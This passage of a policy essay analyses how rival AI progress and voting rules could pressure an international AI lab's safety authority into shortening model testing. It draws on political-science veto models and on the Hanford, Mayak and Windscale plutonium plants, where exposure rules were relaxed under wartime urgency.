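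People inside the rival programs are another source, if they speak candidly. At a conference in Beijing in January 2026, Justin Lin, who led Alibaba's Qwen models, put the chance of a Chinese company passing OpenAI or Anthropic within three to five years below 20%. Tang Jie of Zhipu (now Z.ai) warned that the gap might be widening, according to The Decoder's *Chinese AI industry admits US remains ahead for now*. Yao Shunyu of Tencent was more hopeful and thought China could catch up in that time. Chinese executives have some reason to sound modest, since appearing less threatening invites fewer export controls, but their companies were also raising money that month, which gave them a reason to sound confident.

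The size of the gap affects how likely the rival is to release first. The break-even formula for waiting also requires an estimate of how dangerous that release would be, and the evidence on that is thinner and mixed. GLM-5.2 refused none of ten tasks that asked for working software exploits, and CAISI found that it answered sensitive biological questions more often than American models did. *The AI arms race has a new front* (Thorbecke, 2026) cites an analysis of 857 model releases up to September 2026, only 3.6% of which came with a safety report from the developer. It also reports that Tencent recently published an 81-page safety document with outside evaluations, and that Moonshot reduced the hacking ability of its newest model. A safety authority that had only the members' reports about Chinese recklessness might not hear about either development.

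### Ahead, behind and in a hurry

American officials have used both a large lead and a small one to argue for speed. In June 2026, Brookings' *The Beijing Brief* played clips in which Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described China as "trailing substantially" and wanted to keep it that way, while Interior Secretary Doug Burgum insisted that the US "cannot lose" the race. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* reports that David Sacks took a lead of only six to nine months to mean that "every month counts". After President Xi visited Washington in September 2026, Trump told reporters that he would rather not work more closely with China on AI because the US was "leading by a lot". "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other," he said, according to The Irish Times. That is an argument against cooperation, and it supports speed only indirectly, because cooperation is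 the main way in which both sides could slow down together.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei (2026), the chief executive of Anthropic, proposes that companies slow down enough for safety work and outside evaluators to keep up. He estimates that an extra year or two before models reach critical abilities could greatly reduce the risk. He adds that if the democracies slow by more than their lead over China, Chinese projects will pull ahead. He therefore wants that lead to be as large as possible, to give careful developers more time.

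Based on the published figures, the joint lab's lead is long enough to allow a ninety-day test. If the test delays only the release, the lab can train its next model in the meantime, and each model comes out three months late. That delay is shorter than the smallest gap Epoch has measured, which is four months. If the next training run must also wait for approval, the delays add up. After three of them, the lab would have lost nine months to a rival that kept its own pace, more than the average lead of seven.

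The rival's pace may depend on the leader's. ChinaTalk's article compares Chinese labs to a cyclist riding in another's slipstream, because they train on the outputs of American models (distillation), buy specialised training data after its price has fallen, and copy methods that others have shown to work. The article estimates that China is six to seven months behind, and would be thirteen to fourteen months behind if it could not do these things. So if American labs held each model back for six more months, Chinese labs would start learning from it six months later, and the gap might hardly change. ChinaTalk concedes that evidence on distillation is scarce, and American companies are already making it harder, which would weaken this effect. The Soviet bomb gives the general point some support, since it also came early partly because of what the leader had already done.

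Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, instead measures the American advantage by computing power, which he considers a better measure than a research lead of a few months. He estimates that the US has about nine times as much computing power for AI as China. In the estimate behind ChinaTalk's figures, the top American labs have about sixteen times as much as the Chinese ones. The two comparisons may not cover the same chips, but a council would have to choose between them.

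Zilan Qian, who studies Chinese AI at the research organisation GovAI, doubted in December 2026 that better figures would settle much. People in Washington had told her that the US should first get further ahead and would then be more comfortable slowing down, but when she asked how far ahead was enough, none had a clear answer. In her view, whenever tests show an American lead, people start worrying about something else, such as China's engineers, electricity or data. She answers each of these worries. For instance, of 100 leading Chinese-born AI researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still there in 2025, and cheap power can't replace the advanced chips that China lacks.

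Her account of Washington rests on conversations from one trip, and a government can reasonably worry about things that tests of today's models miss, as the forecasts of the Soviet bomb did. But her question is useful. Members who accept Amodei's reasoning ought to be able to say how large a lead they would need before letting a ninety-day test run in full. If they can't, the size of the lead probably doesn't decide whether they ask for a shorter test.

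## Why a veto gives way when no member disagrees

When the members ask for a shorter test, the safety authority can refuse. In most designs, though, the members can vote to override a refusal, so it lasts only while too few of them want to. Political scientists have studied how much freedom an official body has when its decisions can be overridden, mostly in the US government and the European Union.

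### Officials with several masters

An agency with several overseers is free to the extent that they disagree. Suppose the US Senate likes a regulator's decision and the House of Representatives dislikes it. The decision stands, because reversing it takes a law that both chambers pass. For the same reason, the regulator could have chosen any policy between those the two chambers prefer. Hammond and Knott made this argument about US agencies in *Who Controls the Bureaucracy?* (1996). John Ferejohn and Charles Shipan had already modelled an agency and its overseers in a similar way in *Congressional Influence on Bureaucracy* (1990).

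Tsebelis (2000), in *Veto Players and Institutional Analysis*, defines a veto player as a person or body that must agree before existing policy can change. The more veto players there are, and the more their preferences differ, the harder it is to change policy and the more discretion officials and judges have. In a joint lab, the safety authority can veto the lab's next step, but the veto players in Tsebelis's sense are the members whose votes are needed to override that veto.

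Tsebelis shows that adding a veto player changes nothing if its wishes lie between those of the existing players. He calls such a player "absorbed". In France, for example, some government decrees need the president's signature, which is a formality when the president and the parliamentary majority are on the same side. When President Mitterrand faced a right-wing majority, he refused to sign, and the majority had to pass its measures as ordinary laws. Giving a sixth government a vote on overrides would likewise add no protection if it wanted what the other five wanted.

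Tsebelis also notes that veto players with very different views can't normally change a policy unless it is so out of date that they all want to move it in the same direction. A rival's advance could put a joint lab's testing rule in that position within a week.

*The Institutional Foundations of Intergovernmentalism and Supranationalism in the European Union* (Tsebelis and Garrett, 2001) places seven governments on a line, from the one that wants the least European integration (1) to the one that wants the most (7). The European Commission or the Court of Justice acts first, and the governments can then overturn its decision with a new law. If a new law needs all seven votes, any decision between 1 and 7 stands. If it needs five, only decisions between 3 and 5 stand. If it needs four, the Commission and the Court have no freedom, and policy ends up where government 4 wants it.

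European history fits this fairly well. Until 1987 the governments in practice passed laws only by unanimity, and the Court made its most important decisions in those years. Its influence declined after the governments began using weighted majorities. Tsebelis also cites a study by Susanne Lohmann, who found that the German central bank was more independent when opposing majorities controlled the two houses of parliament.

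American evidence supports this, with some gaps. Clinton, Lewis and Selin (2014) surveyed nearly 2,000 federal executives in 128 agencies and found that Congress had less influence over an agency when more of its committees oversaw it. They measured that influence relative to the president's, so the president, rather than the agency, may have gained some of what Congress lost. Shipan (2004), in *Regulatory Regimes, Agency Actions, and the Conditional Nature of Congressional Influence*, studied the Food and Drug Administration, which resembles a safety authority because companies need its approval to sell a drug. He found that it followed the preferences of Congress under some conditions and acted on its own under others. In all these cases the masters disagreed to varying degrees. None of the studies covers a group of masters changing their minds together, so for that case we have to rely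 on the model.

### Five members and eight months of testing

Suppose a joint lab has five members, and the only decision is how many months to test a new model. The members want 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 months, and each prefers the option closest to its own figure. The safety authority orders 8 months. If four of the five members agree, they can replace that order with another figure.

The order stands, because only the members that want 2, 4 and 6 months would vote for a shorter test. The members would overturn an order of 9 months, since the member that wants 8 would join those three. They would also overturn an order of 3 months, because four members want a longer test. The authority can therefore choose any length from 4 to 8 months.

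Then a rival program announces a stronger model, and the members want tests of 1, 2, 2, 3 and 3 months. All five want less than the 8 months ordered, so they override the order under any voting rule. The longest test they would leave in place is 3 months, because only three members would vote to cut it further. The result would still be 3 months if an override required all five votes.

| Votes needed to override | Longest test that stands before the rival's advance | After it | After it, if an override costs each member 2 months |
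|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 5 | 6 months | 2 months | 4 months |
| 4 of 5 | 8 months | 3 months | 5 months |
| 5 of 5 | 10 months | 3 months | 5 months |

Before the rival's advance, each extra vote required adds two months of testing. Afterwards, requiring a fifth vote adds nothing, partly because the two most cautious members happen to want the same length of test. If one of them wanted 4 months, unanimity would preserve a 4-month test, but no voting rule can preserve a longer test than the most cautious member wants. A high threshold protects the authority against a faction, such as the members that wanted 2 and 4 months at the start, but not against a change in what every member wants. Forethought's plan for an international project has the same limit. Its two-thirds majority for major decisions stops the US from deciding alone, but it wouldn't slow the nine founders if they were all in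 a hurry.

### What an override costs

In the analysis so far, the members could override the authority without spending time or money. Tsebelis and Garrett make the same assumption in their basic model, but add that revising a treaty takes both, which gives the Court more latitude.

Let *c* be the number of extra months of testing each member would accept to avoid an override, which might bring delay, bad publicity, or the loss of a licence that the lab needs. Suppose *c* is 2. If the authority orders 5 months, the members that want 3 could gain at most two months by overriding it, which is no more than *c*. They have no reason to vote for an override, and without them there are only three votes. If the authority orders 5½ months, replacing that with 3 would gain every member two and a half months, so all five vote for it.

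The longest test the members won't override is therefore 3 + *c* months, whether an override takes four votes or five. With *c* = 2, that is 5 months. Raising *c* by one month adds a month of testing even when the members are unanimous, which a higher voting threshold can't do. To keep the original 8 months, the authority would need an override to be as bad for each member as five months of testing.

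A rival's advance can also reduce *c*. Bad publicity hurts a minister about as much after the announcement as before, but each month of delay now seems worse. If a month of delay worries the members twice as much, they will accept only one extra month of testing to avoid publicity they would once have accepted two months to avoid, and the longest test that stands falls from 5 months to 4. A compulsory waiting period should hold its value better, because it is itself a delay. But it has to begin when the members ask to stop testing. If they can vote on the first day, a two-month wait will end before the three months of testing they want anyway are over.

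Members may also differ in how much an override would hurt them, and then the voting threshold matters again. Suppose an override would hurt one of the two members that want 3 months as much as four extra months of testing, perhaps because its parliament would object, and would not hurt the others. If four votes are enough, the other four outvote it and the longest test the authority can require is 3 months. If an override needs all five votes, the authority can require up to 7 months. Unanimity lets the authority rely on the member that an override would hurt most.

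Economists' models of central banks include a similar arrangement, in which the government can dismiss the head of the bank at some loss to itself. The bank follows its own policy in ordinary times and gives way when a shock is extreme, as the government wants. Members of a joint lab could defend a moderate *c* on the same grounds, since the authority would win ordinary arguments and lose only when all the members thought the stakes were very high. That would be a good result if they were right about the rival. But they will think the stakes are very high whenever the rival makes an alarming announcement, so the arrangement protects the authority least when it is under the most pressure.

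### Giving way before the vote

Members will seldom have to vote to override the authority. It can usually guess what they want, and it can do better by giving way than by waiting for the vote.

The veto gives way because whoever drafts the override chooses the replacement. Tsebelis calls this agenda control. A player who can make a take-it-or-leave-it offer gets the option it likes best among those the others will accept. Suppose the authority insists on 8 months of testing, an override has no drawbacks for the members, and the member that wants 1 month drafts the proposal. Given a choice between 1 and 8, even the members that want 3 will accept 1, because it is closer to 3. The authority ends up with 1 month, when it could have kept 3 by ordering 3. An authority that cared only about testing would therefore order 3, even if nobody bribed or threatened it.

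If the authority is unsure how long a delay the members will tolerate, it may order a shorter one than they would have accepted. Suppose it is certain they would accept 3 months. It thinks they would accept 5 with probability *p*, but would otherwise override the order and allow only 1. Ordering 5 months then gives an average delay of 1 + 4*p* months, which is longer than 3 only if *p* is more than one half.

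Calvert, McCubbins and Weingast (1989), in *A Theory of Political Control and Agency Discretion*, describe the extreme form of this. In their simplest model, only officials take an active part in policymaking, yet all their choices can be traced to the preferences of elected politicians. *The Myth of Runaway Bureaucracy* (*Regulation*, 1982) had argued that Congress doesn't need hearings or investigations to direct an agency, because the agency's incentives largely lead it to do what Congress wants. Weingast and Moran (1983), in *Regulatory Policymaking by the Federal Trade Commission*, tested this on the agency that enforces US competition and consumer law, and found substantial evidence that Congress systematically influenced its decisions. The study covers only one agency, but its result is what we would expect if officials give way before anyone orders them to.

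The European Court of Justice seems at times to adjust its rulings to the governments' views. Tsebelis and Garrett cite Kilroy's finding that the Court tended not to rule against the stated positions of certain coalitions of governments, and that it sometimes changed its approach after government leaders had spoken publicly. But the Court has also misjudged the governments. In the Maastricht Treaty of 1992, they added a protocol overriding its ruling on occupational pensions. The protocol needed the consent of every member state, the highest threshold a treaty can set, but that requirement didn't prevent this because no government wanted to defend the ruling.

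A joint lab whose members have never overridden its safety authority might have a very strong authority or a very weak one. Comparing the testing time the authority's examiners recommended with the time its head ordered would be more useful than counting overrides, especially in the weeks after a rival's announcement. If the head's orders fall further short of the recommendations in those weeks, the authority is probably giving way.

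Giving way shortens testing and may also mislead the public. If the authority insists on 8 months and is overruled, everyone can see that the members chose to take the risk, but if it quietly orders 3, the public may believe that the tests required only 3. Tsebelis and Garrett assume that officials avoid being overturned because it damages their reputation for impartiality. A safety authority may instead worry that giving way will damage its reputation, since people outside the lab will rely on its approval when they decide whether to trust the model.

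### Quieter ways around an order

Members that don't want to override the authority publicly can use their control of appointments and the budget instead. They can also read its mandate more narrowly. If the treaty requires approval for a "new model", the council could decide that an upgraded version of an approved model isn't new, and the lab could then release the upgrade without approval.

These tools may weaken the authority more than a formal override would. In Forethought's plan, a simple majority settles most ordinary questions, presumably including budgets. In the five-member example, a simple majority wants 2 months, not 3. A budget vote also attracts little attention, so its drawbacks for the members are smaller than those of an override. The authority can resist only until the members prefer the easiest way around it. If the drawbacks of using the budget are equivalent to half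 a month, raising those of a formal override from two months to five changes nothing.

An official who answers to five members that all want the same thing has more reason to fear losing office than one whose members disagree. The threat may still be weaker than it sounds. Tsebelis and Garrett observe that European commissioners and judges serve renewable terms and don't seem much constrained by the prospect of not being reappointed, but those officials answered to governments that disagreed about integration.

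Disagreement among masters can also limit an agency's freedom when it is created. MacDonald (2009), summarising earlier studies, writes that US lawmakers who disagree with the president give agencies less discretion, and set up independent commissions, so that the president can't steer them. Founders of a joint lab who distrust one another might likewise write a detailed mandate for an authority that no single member controls. In the five-member example, the treaty is already in force. The authority's independence rests on a text that the members wrote when they disagreed, and now that they agree, their council can reinterpret or amend it.

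### Where the model is too simple

Bendor and Meirowitz (2004) complain in *Spatial Models of Delegation* that few models of this kind go beyond a core set of standard assumptions. The five-member example makes several of these assumptions. Each member has one preferred number of months, everyone knows these numbers, and nothing the authority does can change them.

Real members care about what is tested as well as how long testing takes. One might worry most about biological weapons and another about hacking. Each member's preferred order is a point on a map, with months of testing along one axis and the share of testing spent on biological weapons along the other. If an override needs unanimity, the members can't override any order inside the shape that the points enclose. After the rival's advance, that shape is a strip, perhaps long on the question of what to test but only 1 to 3 months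 wide. The authority can decide what to test, but it still can't order 8 months of testing. If a simple majority can override, the authority is worse off than in the original example, because with two questions to decide there is nearly always some change that a majority prefers to the existing order.

A second issue does help if the members can't vote on the testing time without reopening that issue too. Suppose overriding the authority also means renegotiating who gets access to the model, and the members disagree about access. Some may then prefer to leave the order alone, which amounts to a higher *c*.

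Members may also doubt one another's alarm, especially when the estimate of the rival's progress comes from a government whose companies would profit from an early release. If one member doesn't believe the estimate and still wants an 8-month test, while the others want 1, 2, 2 and 3 months, an override that needs four votes leaves a 3-month test and one that needs five leaves 8. If two members want 8, the test stays at 8 under either rule. So the veto gives way only when the rival's advance persuades nearly everyone, and requiring a unanimous override is useful in case all but one are persuaded. But a lone doubter has a strong bargaining position. The other members can offer it chips, money or a data centre, and a mildly sceptical government may accept.

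An authority can also change the members' minds, which the formal model rules out. Caughey and colleagues (2009) note that research traditions have understood agency autonomy in very different ways. Case studies pay more attention than formal models do to an agency's reputation and its ability to influence what politicians want. Suppose that six weeks into testing, the authority finds that the AI model gives working instructions for making a dangerous pathogen. The members might then want 4, 5, 5, 6 and 7 months, and the authority could hold testing at 6 months if overriding it takes four votes, or at 7 if it takes five. Of all the objections, this one restores the most power to the authority, because changing what the members want works under any voting rule.

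But the authority needs time to gather such evidence. If the members have already cut the test to 3 months, it won't reveal a problem that would have appeared in the fifth. A clean first month may also persuade the members that they need even less testing.

The members also know that the authority tends to want longer tests, so they may discount its warnings. Tsebelis and Garrett raise a similar doubt about the European Court, which some scholars had argued could push integration forward because it appeared to be merely applying the law. They reply that governments usually understand quite well what the Court wants. A safety authority would therefore need evidence that the members' own experts could check, such as a test they could rerun.

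Even then, a minister may accept that the model is dangerous and still want to release it in three months if she believes the rival is about to release something worse.

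## Waiting times and exposure limits relaxed in bomb production, 1944 to 1957

The engineers who made plutonium for the first atomic bombs had a wait they could shorten, and unlike a government that cuts a ninety-day test to thirty days, they could calculate how much danger each day of waiting removed.

Plutonium forms in uranium fuel inside a reactor. To extract it, workers dissolve the fuel in acid, and the dissolving fuel gives off radioactive iodine. The gas settles on pasture, passes into cows' milk and collects in the human thyroid gland, where it can cause cancer. Most of the danger comes from iodine-131, which has a half-life of about eight days, so half of any amount decays in that time. Plants therefore store used fuel for a while before dissolving it, which engineers call cooling. After *t* days, the share of iodine-131 left is

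(1/2)^(*t*/8)

About 25% of the iodine-131 remains in the fuel after 16 days of cooling, about 4% after 36 days and about 0.04% after 90 days. Cutting the cooling time by eight days doubles the amount left.

Between 1944 and 1957, three plants that made bomb material accepted more exposure than their own rules or earlier practice allowed: Hanford in the United States, Mayak in the Soviet Union and Windscale in Britain.

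### Hanford's cooling times

Hanford, in Washington state, began dissolving fuel in December 1944, a few weeks after the Alsos mission found that Germany had no bomb. The chemical company DuPont ran the site for the army. Nobody reliably recorded the iodine leaving its chimneys, so Heeb (1993), in *Iodine-131 Releases from the Hanford Site, 1944 through 1947*, calculated it from the plant's daily records. He used the reactors' heat output to work out how much iodine the fuel contained, and the dates when each load left the reactor and was dissolved to work out how much had decayed, though some of the dissolving dates were missing. About 90% of the iodine still in the fuel when workers dissolved it escaped.

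Heeb ran the calculation a hundred times, each time filling the gaps with different plausible values. The runs averaged a total release of 685,000 curies over the four years (the curie is a unit of radioactivity) and ranged from 616,000 to 775,000. An earlier estimate of 406,000 curies relied on monthly averages because researchers had not yet found the detailed records in storage. More than 80% of the total, 555,000 curies, escaped in 1945.

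The National Research Council's *Objectives and Goals of HEDR*, a review by a panel of American scientists, judged Heeb's estimate sound. It also states that in the early years Hanford dissolved its fuel "after only a few days of cooling", and that cooling later lasted about six months. Heeb's figures contradict the first claim, since the shortest monthly average was 33 days, in December 1944. If the fuel dissolved in 1945 had cooled for only four days, it would have released more than nine million curies.

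| Month | Fuel dissolved (tons) | Average cooling (days) | Iodine-131 left after that time | Released (curies) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 1945 | 7 | 53 | 1% | 2,100 |
| May 1945 | 50 | 37 | 4% | 74,500 |
| September 1945 | 71 | 36 | 4% | 88,700 |
| October 1945 | 117 | 41 | 3% | 92,100 |
| June 1946 | 64 | 72 | 0.2% | 4,600 |
| December 1947 | 50 | 99 | 0.02% | under 300 |

The tonnages, cooling times and releases come from Heeb. The share of iodine left is calculated from the average cooling time, so it is only approximate for months when some fuel cooled much longer than the rest.

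Between February and May 1945 the average cooling time fell by sixteen days, which quadrupled the iodine left in each ton of fuel, and the plant dissolved seven times as much fuel. The National Research Council attributes the short cooling to the urgency of recovering plutonium. That fits the spring and early summer, when the army wanted material for its first bombs, but it fits the autumn less well. Japan announced its surrender on 15 August 1945, yet September and October were Hanford's two worst months for iodine releases, and half of that year's iodine escaped from September onward. Only about 30% of the four-year total had escaped by the end of July, when the plutonium for the bombs exploded that summer had to be ready.

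One possible reason is that shortening the cooling time speeds up deliveries only once, while restoring it interrupts them. Cutting the wait from 53 days to 37 delivers the first plutonium sixteen days sooner, but monthly output afterward is no higher because the reactors limit it. Restoring the old wait all at once would stop deliveries for sixteen days. Hanford's managers avoided such a gap by lengthening the wait gradually, from 41 days in October 1945 to 99 in December 1947, or a little over two days a month. By my arithmetic, that delayed about 7% of each month's output.

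A joint lab would face the same asymmetry. If its council cut testing from ninety days to thirty for one model, going back to ninety for the next would delay that release by two months while the rival program kept releasing models.

### What the health staff could forbid

Hanford's own health physicists, led by Herbert Parker, measured radiation, tried to protect workers and neighbours, and influenced when the plant dissolved fuel. In the Department of Energy's *Oral History of John W. Healy* (1995), Healy, who joined Parker's staff in 1944, recalls that a meteorologist had released smoke near the plants to learn when the air would dilute it best, and that Hanford used the results to time its work. According to Heeb, the plant banned dissolving on the day shift from June 1945 because conditions were better at night.

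The ban came in the same summer as some of the shortest cooling times. It moved the iodine releases to a better time of day but did not reduce the amount. Neither Healy nor Heeb describes the health staff ever refusing to let fuel go into the acid because it had not cooled long enough.

People downwind could not object, because they didn't know. ACHRE's *What We Now Know*, part of a 1990s report by a US advisory committee on radiation experiments, says General Groves turned down a practice evacuation because he thought it would destroy the project's security. It also describes how a Hanford biologist named Karl Herde visited farms in 1946 with two security agents, who introduced him as an animal specialist from the Department of Agriculture. He held a radiation detector to the throats of cattle when their owners weren't looking.

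The health staff therefore knew that cattle were taking up iodine, but they missed the route through milk. Healy says that Hanford's biologists were feeding iodine to sheep to find out how much would harm them, and that Parker worried mainly about grazing animals. A dairy scientist or a local doctor might have made the connection sooner, but neither had access to the measurements.

The harm to people near Hanford is hard to measure. A long federal study of about 3,400 people who had lived nearby as children ended in 2002 and found no link between their estimated doses and thyroid disease. Errors in the dose estimates could have hidden a modest effect, so the result is stronger evidence against a very large effect than against a small one. ACHRE had predicted that, after decades of secrecy, many residents would not believe any federally funded study, even a well-run one.

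The rules became stricter after the war. In 1947 the Atomic Energy Commission, a civilian agency, took over from the army, and its safety panel concluded that "the degree of risk justified in wartime is no longer appropriate". The chair of a later working group on chimney gases wanted a limit of zero for the time being. Hanford lengthened its cooling times, began installing scrubbers in 1948 to remove iodine from the exhaust, and by 1949 had cut its daily releases to about a thousandth of their wartime peak. The United States still had the only atomic bombs, so nobody could argue that a rival was about to overtake it.

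### The Green Run

Healy had put an air filter on a mountain near Hanford, and it picked up debris from the Soviet test of August 1949. The US Air Force now hoped to estimate how much plutonium the Soviets were making by detecting gases from their plants. It had already tried its instruments at Hanford, but the plant had become so clean that they detected nothing beyond two miles. On 25 October, representatives of the Air Force, the Atomic Energy Commission and General Electric, which had replaced DuPont, agreed that Hanford would deliberately make a much dirtier release.

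The experiment was called the Green Run because fuel that has cooled only briefly is "green". On 3 December 1949, the plant dissolved fuel that had cooled for 16 days instead of the usual 90 to 100, and left the scrubbers off. According to the National Park Service, the planners wanted to copy Soviet practice. About 8,000 curies of iodine-131 escaped. With 90 days of cooling and working scrubbers, which removed an estimated 90% of the iodine, the same fuel would have released a little over one curie. GAO's *Nuclear Health and Safety* (1993), a fact sheet from Congress's auditors, puts the total radioactive release at almost 28,000 curies and confirms that the plant intentionally relaxed some safety procedures.

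The Green Run was far smaller than the routine releases of 1945, though it is sometimes described as Hanford's largest release. Its iodine release equaled about 1% of the 1944–47 total and was less than a tenth of the release in either September or October 1945. Measurements of another gas from the same night suggest that the iodine release was nearer 11,000 curies, which doesn't change the comparison.

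ACHRE makes the narrower claim that the Green Run was almost certainly the largest release in a single day. That is plausible, since the average in October 1945 was about 3,000 curies a day. But Heeb warns that his estimates for individual days could be off by 50% to a factor of two, so a day of unusually high releases in 1945 may have come close.

Healy prepared the plans and gave the order to start. He could choose the night, and he postponed the run twice because of the weather, but he could not choose whether it happened. As he understood it, the decision "was made at the top", and Parker told him that they were going to do it. ACHRE mentions suggestions that the Air Force insisted on going ahead in poor weather, but Healy remembered no pressure from it. He worried that if they waited much longer, the iodine would decay and the fuel would be useless for the experiment.

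Healy had planned for fuel cooled for 20 days and learned only later that the plant had loaded 16-day fuel. He had expected a release of three or four thousand curies. Four fewer days of cooling would have increased the release by only about 40%, so his memory or the original estimate must also have been wrong. The wind also died and reversed at about two in the morning, carrying the plume toward the towns of Richland, Pasco and Kennewick. Contamination on some vegetation reached 400 times the level that Hanford then considered safe for livestock to eat permanently. Healy couldn't return to his office for two weeks because people kept picking up iodine on their shoes and setting off the detectors.

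Parker reported that the risk to personnel had been "negligible", but also that his staff "would resist a proposed repetition of the tests". The word "resist" suggests that they had no power to forbid a release. Healy was sure that Parker would have fought the Green Run if he had known about exposure through milk, and thought that it would never have taken place if he himself had worked out that route. He may be right, but he said so 45 years later, and the two men would have had to persuade three organisations that had already agreed to the release.

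The Green Run achieved little. Aircraft detected the gases more than a hundred miles away, but ACHRE noted that plutonium plants release too little to detect from outside Soviet airspace. ACHRE found no mention of the experiment in the Air Force's classified histories of atomic intelligence, and a 1952 government report on detection methods mentions it only in a list of past uses of one instrument. Mark Goodman, who studied these releases, notes that the Green Run stayed secret until 1986 and that the government acknowledged its intelligence purpose only in 1993.

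### Mayak

The first reactor at the Soviet plutonium plant in the southern Urals, now called Mayak, started up in June 1948. The plant's workers had a dose limit of 0.1 roentgen per six-hour shift, or about 30 a year. For the radiation involved, a roentgen roughly equals a rem, the unit in which dosimetrists recorded the workers' doses. Most countries now limit radiation workers to an average of 2 rem a year.

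The 30 rem limit officially remained in force, but doses rose far above it. In the plant's film-badge records, which Russian researchers began publishing around 1990, the average dose was about 90 rem for reactor workers in 1949 and over 100 rem for chemical plant workers in 1951. Film badges were crude then, and later dosimetry has revised many individual doses, but errors large enough to bring the averages under 30 rem are unlikely.

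Part of the reactor workers' dose came from a single decision. In January 1949 the reactor had to stop because water was leaking and corroding the tubes that held the fuel. The normal way to unload it, dropping the fuel out of the bottom, would have damaged the fuel, and the Soviet Union didn't have enough uranium for a second load. The managers had workers pull tens of thousands of fuel slugs out through the top, sort them by hand and put the good ones back. Igor Kurchatov, the scientific head of the bomb program, joined in the sorting and received a large dose. The reactor was running again within about two months, and the Soviet Union tested its bomb that August.

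Nobody outside the program could have stopped this. Any complaint would have gone to Lavrenti Beria, Stalin's deputy and a former head of the secret police, who oversaw the whole project and had set the deadline. Doctors at the plant's own clinic found workers with signs of radiation sickness and got many of them moved to cleaner jobs, which probably saved lives. But the doctors still eventually diagnosed chronic radiation sickness in well over a thousand people, and like Hanford's health staff, they couldn't change the schedule that caused the harm.

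The plant also had more liquid waste than it could store, and between 1949 and 1956 it poured about 76 million cubic metres into the small Techa river. Dosimetrists later estimated the radioactivity at about 2.75 million curies, most of it released in 1950 and 1951. Almost 30,000 people lived in villages along the river, and many drank from it because they had few wells. Surveyors began checking the villages in 1951, after most of the waste had gone in. The authorities then sent the worst waste to a lake instead, forbade people to use the river and moved about 7,500 villagers away over the following years, without explaining why. Follow-up studies have found more leukaemia and other cancers among villagers with higher doses.

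Hanford's managers knew that iodine was escaping and wrongly thought they understood where it went. In the villagers' case, Mayak's managers began discharging waste and left the measurements until later. When a joint lab's safety authority accepts less testing because a rival is gaining, it may be making either mistake, and it can't tell which until the results come in.

### Windscale

Britain made its plutonium in two reactors, known as piles, at Windscale on the Cumberland coast. Fans cooled the fuel by blowing air through channels in a large block of graphite, and the air went out through tall chimneys. In 1954 the government decided to build a hydrogen bomb, for which it also wanted tritium, a form of hydrogen that the piles could make from lithium. By 1957 international pressure to ban nuclear tests was growing. This added to the urgency created by rivals, because Britain wanted to test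 a hydrogen bomb before a ban, partly to persuade the United States to share its weapons secrets again.

To get more tritium, the engineers put more lithium in each cartridge and less metal around it, which left the cartridges with less protection against heat. The managers also relaxed a rule about the graphite, which stores energy as neutrons strike it and can release that energy suddenly as heat. After an unexpected release in 1952, the staff began annealing each pile, which meant deliberately heating it from time to time to let the energy out in a controlled way. They measured the interval between anneals by how much energy the pile had produced. Because every anneal interrupted production, the managers lengthened that interval in steps, and by October 1957 it was roughly twice what it had been at the start.

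The staff began an anneal of the first pile on 7 October 1957. The next day they thought some of the graphite was cooling too soon and heated the pile again. Their thermometers were placed for normal running, not for an anneal, and parts of the pile were hotter than they knew. On 10 October they found fuel burning. They tried carbon dioxide, which did nothing, and the following morning they poured in water, although they feared an explosion. The water and shutting off the air put the fire out.

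The first estimates were that about 20,000 curies of iodine-131 escaped, and later estimates are higher. Filters on the chimneys caught much of the other radioactive material. The physicist John Cockcroft had insisted on adding them late in construction, and some engineers had considered them a waste of money. Scientists worked out a safe level of iodine in milk within days, and the authorities banned milk from about 200 square miles for several weeks. Healy, who went to England to help review the accident, at first thought the limit absurdly strict and then saw how the British had derived it. He later calculated that the Green Run had contaminated twice the area with about a fifth of the iodine. Estimates of the deaths from the fire range from a few dozen to somewhat over a hundred, all calculated from radiation doses because nobody can identify the individual cases.

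The Atomic Energy Authority, set up in 1954, owned the piles, ran them and judged whether they were safe. William Penney, who led Britain's bomb design, chaired the inquiry into the fire. His report, finished within two weeks, named the second heating as the most likely cause and criticised the instruments, the organisation and the staff's decisions. Prime Minister Harold Macmillan kept the full report secret because he feared it would damage his negotiations with President Eisenhower over nuclear cooperation. The public got a shorter account that put more weight on errors of judgement by the staff. The full text came out in 1988.

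In one sense the hurry succeeded. Britain exploded a hydrogen bomb with a yield of over a megaton on 8 November 1957, four weeks after the fire, and signed a nuclear agreement with the United States in July 1958. The three nuclear powers stopped testing later that year. But neither pile ever ran again, and we can't tell how much their extra output contributed to the test or the agreement.

Parliament responded in 1959 with a law that required operators of nuclear reactors to hold a licence, and the government set up the Nuclear Installations Inspectorate to enforce it. The inspectors, who were outside the reactors' management, could refuse a licence or attach conditions to it. The law covered the electricity companies but exempted the Atomic Energy Authority, which made material for bombs. The inspectorate was founded because of the Windscale fire, but it had no power over Windscale until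 1971, when a separate state company took over the site.

### From plutonium plants to an AI lab

The three relaxations took different forms. Windscale's managers lengthened an interval step by step, while at Hanford the cooling time fell within three months and then stayed low for half a year. The Green Run was a single exception, agreed in advance. At Mayak the official limit did not change. A treaty that required its members to report every change to a testing rule would have caught the longer interval at Windscale and the Green Run, but not the doses at Mayak, which someone could have caught only by comparing the limit with the badge records.

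At all three plants, everyone with the power to stop the work agreed to go on, and kept the risk secret from most of the people who bore it. Some agreed even though they were in danger themselves. Kurchatov sorted radioactive fuel with his own hands, and the Green Run's plume drifted over the town where Hanford's managers and their families lived. Their own danger didn't make them stop, which is a reason to doubt that ministers would be much more careful because a bad AI release could hurt them too.

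These cases are weak grounds for predicting what a council of nine governments would do. Each plant answered to one government, and people in a military chain of command may agree because they have little choice. The Green Run is the closest parallel, since three organisations with different interests approved it together, but two were arms of the same government and the third was its contractor. The plants also had no safety authority with a legal veto. Parker's staff and the doctors at Mayak gave advice, so their failure to stop the work is weak evidence of how a body would act if the plant needed its approval by law.

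The cases are also a biased sample. Historians know about Hanford, Mayak and Windscale because the releases were large and the secrets eventually came out. If managers at a plant wanted to shorten a waiting time and were overruled, the record would be a memo in a file, and nobody has counted those memos.

Waiting also works differently for fuel and for AI models. Iodine-131 decays at a known rate whether or not anyone examines the fuel, but a ninety-day wait makes a model safer only if examiners find a problem and the lab fixes it. Members of a joint lab could therefore argue, sometimes correctly, that thirty days with more examiners would do as much as ninety. Hanford's managers shortened the cooling time even though extra staff could not have made the iodine decay faster.

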